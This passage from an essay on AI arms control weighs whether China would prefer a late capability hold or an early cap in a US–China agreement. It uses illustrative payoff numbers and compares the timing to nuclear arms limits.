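A late hold like Plan A offers the lagging country more in the end. That country would get the published algorithms, a larger share of the world's chips and a capability ceiling that its companies could reach. But it would have to wait several years, during which the leader could pull further ahead or break the deal just as AI was becoming decisive.

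Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese leaders value the full equality of a late hold at 100, the small permanent gap of an early cap at 80, and losing the race at 0. They should then prefer the late hold if they think it is at least 80 per cent as likely to last as the early cap. If they give the early cap a 75 per cent chance of lasting, the late hold needs a 60 per cent chance. A lagging country that distrusts the leader might therefore choose the early cap, even though it offers less. If today's gap already worried Chinese leaders so much that they valued the early cap at only 50, the late hold would need only a 38 per cent chance.

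China may not see itself as lagging. The same critic notes that China leads the United States in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and much else, and doubts that such a confident country would accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind usually does.

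This makes timing difficult, because one side may lose interest as the other becomes keener. The two are most likely to agree when they are nearly equal and neither is sure of winning. The United States and the Soviet Union reached their first major nuclear limits as their arsenals became roughly equal, and Vaynman and Volpe think China is avoiding nuclear talks now because it wants to catch up first. An eight-month gap in AI is fairly close to equality, which favours signing an agreement soon. Plan A could start with the two countries that close, but it would then have to keep them close for several years before they reached the ceiling.
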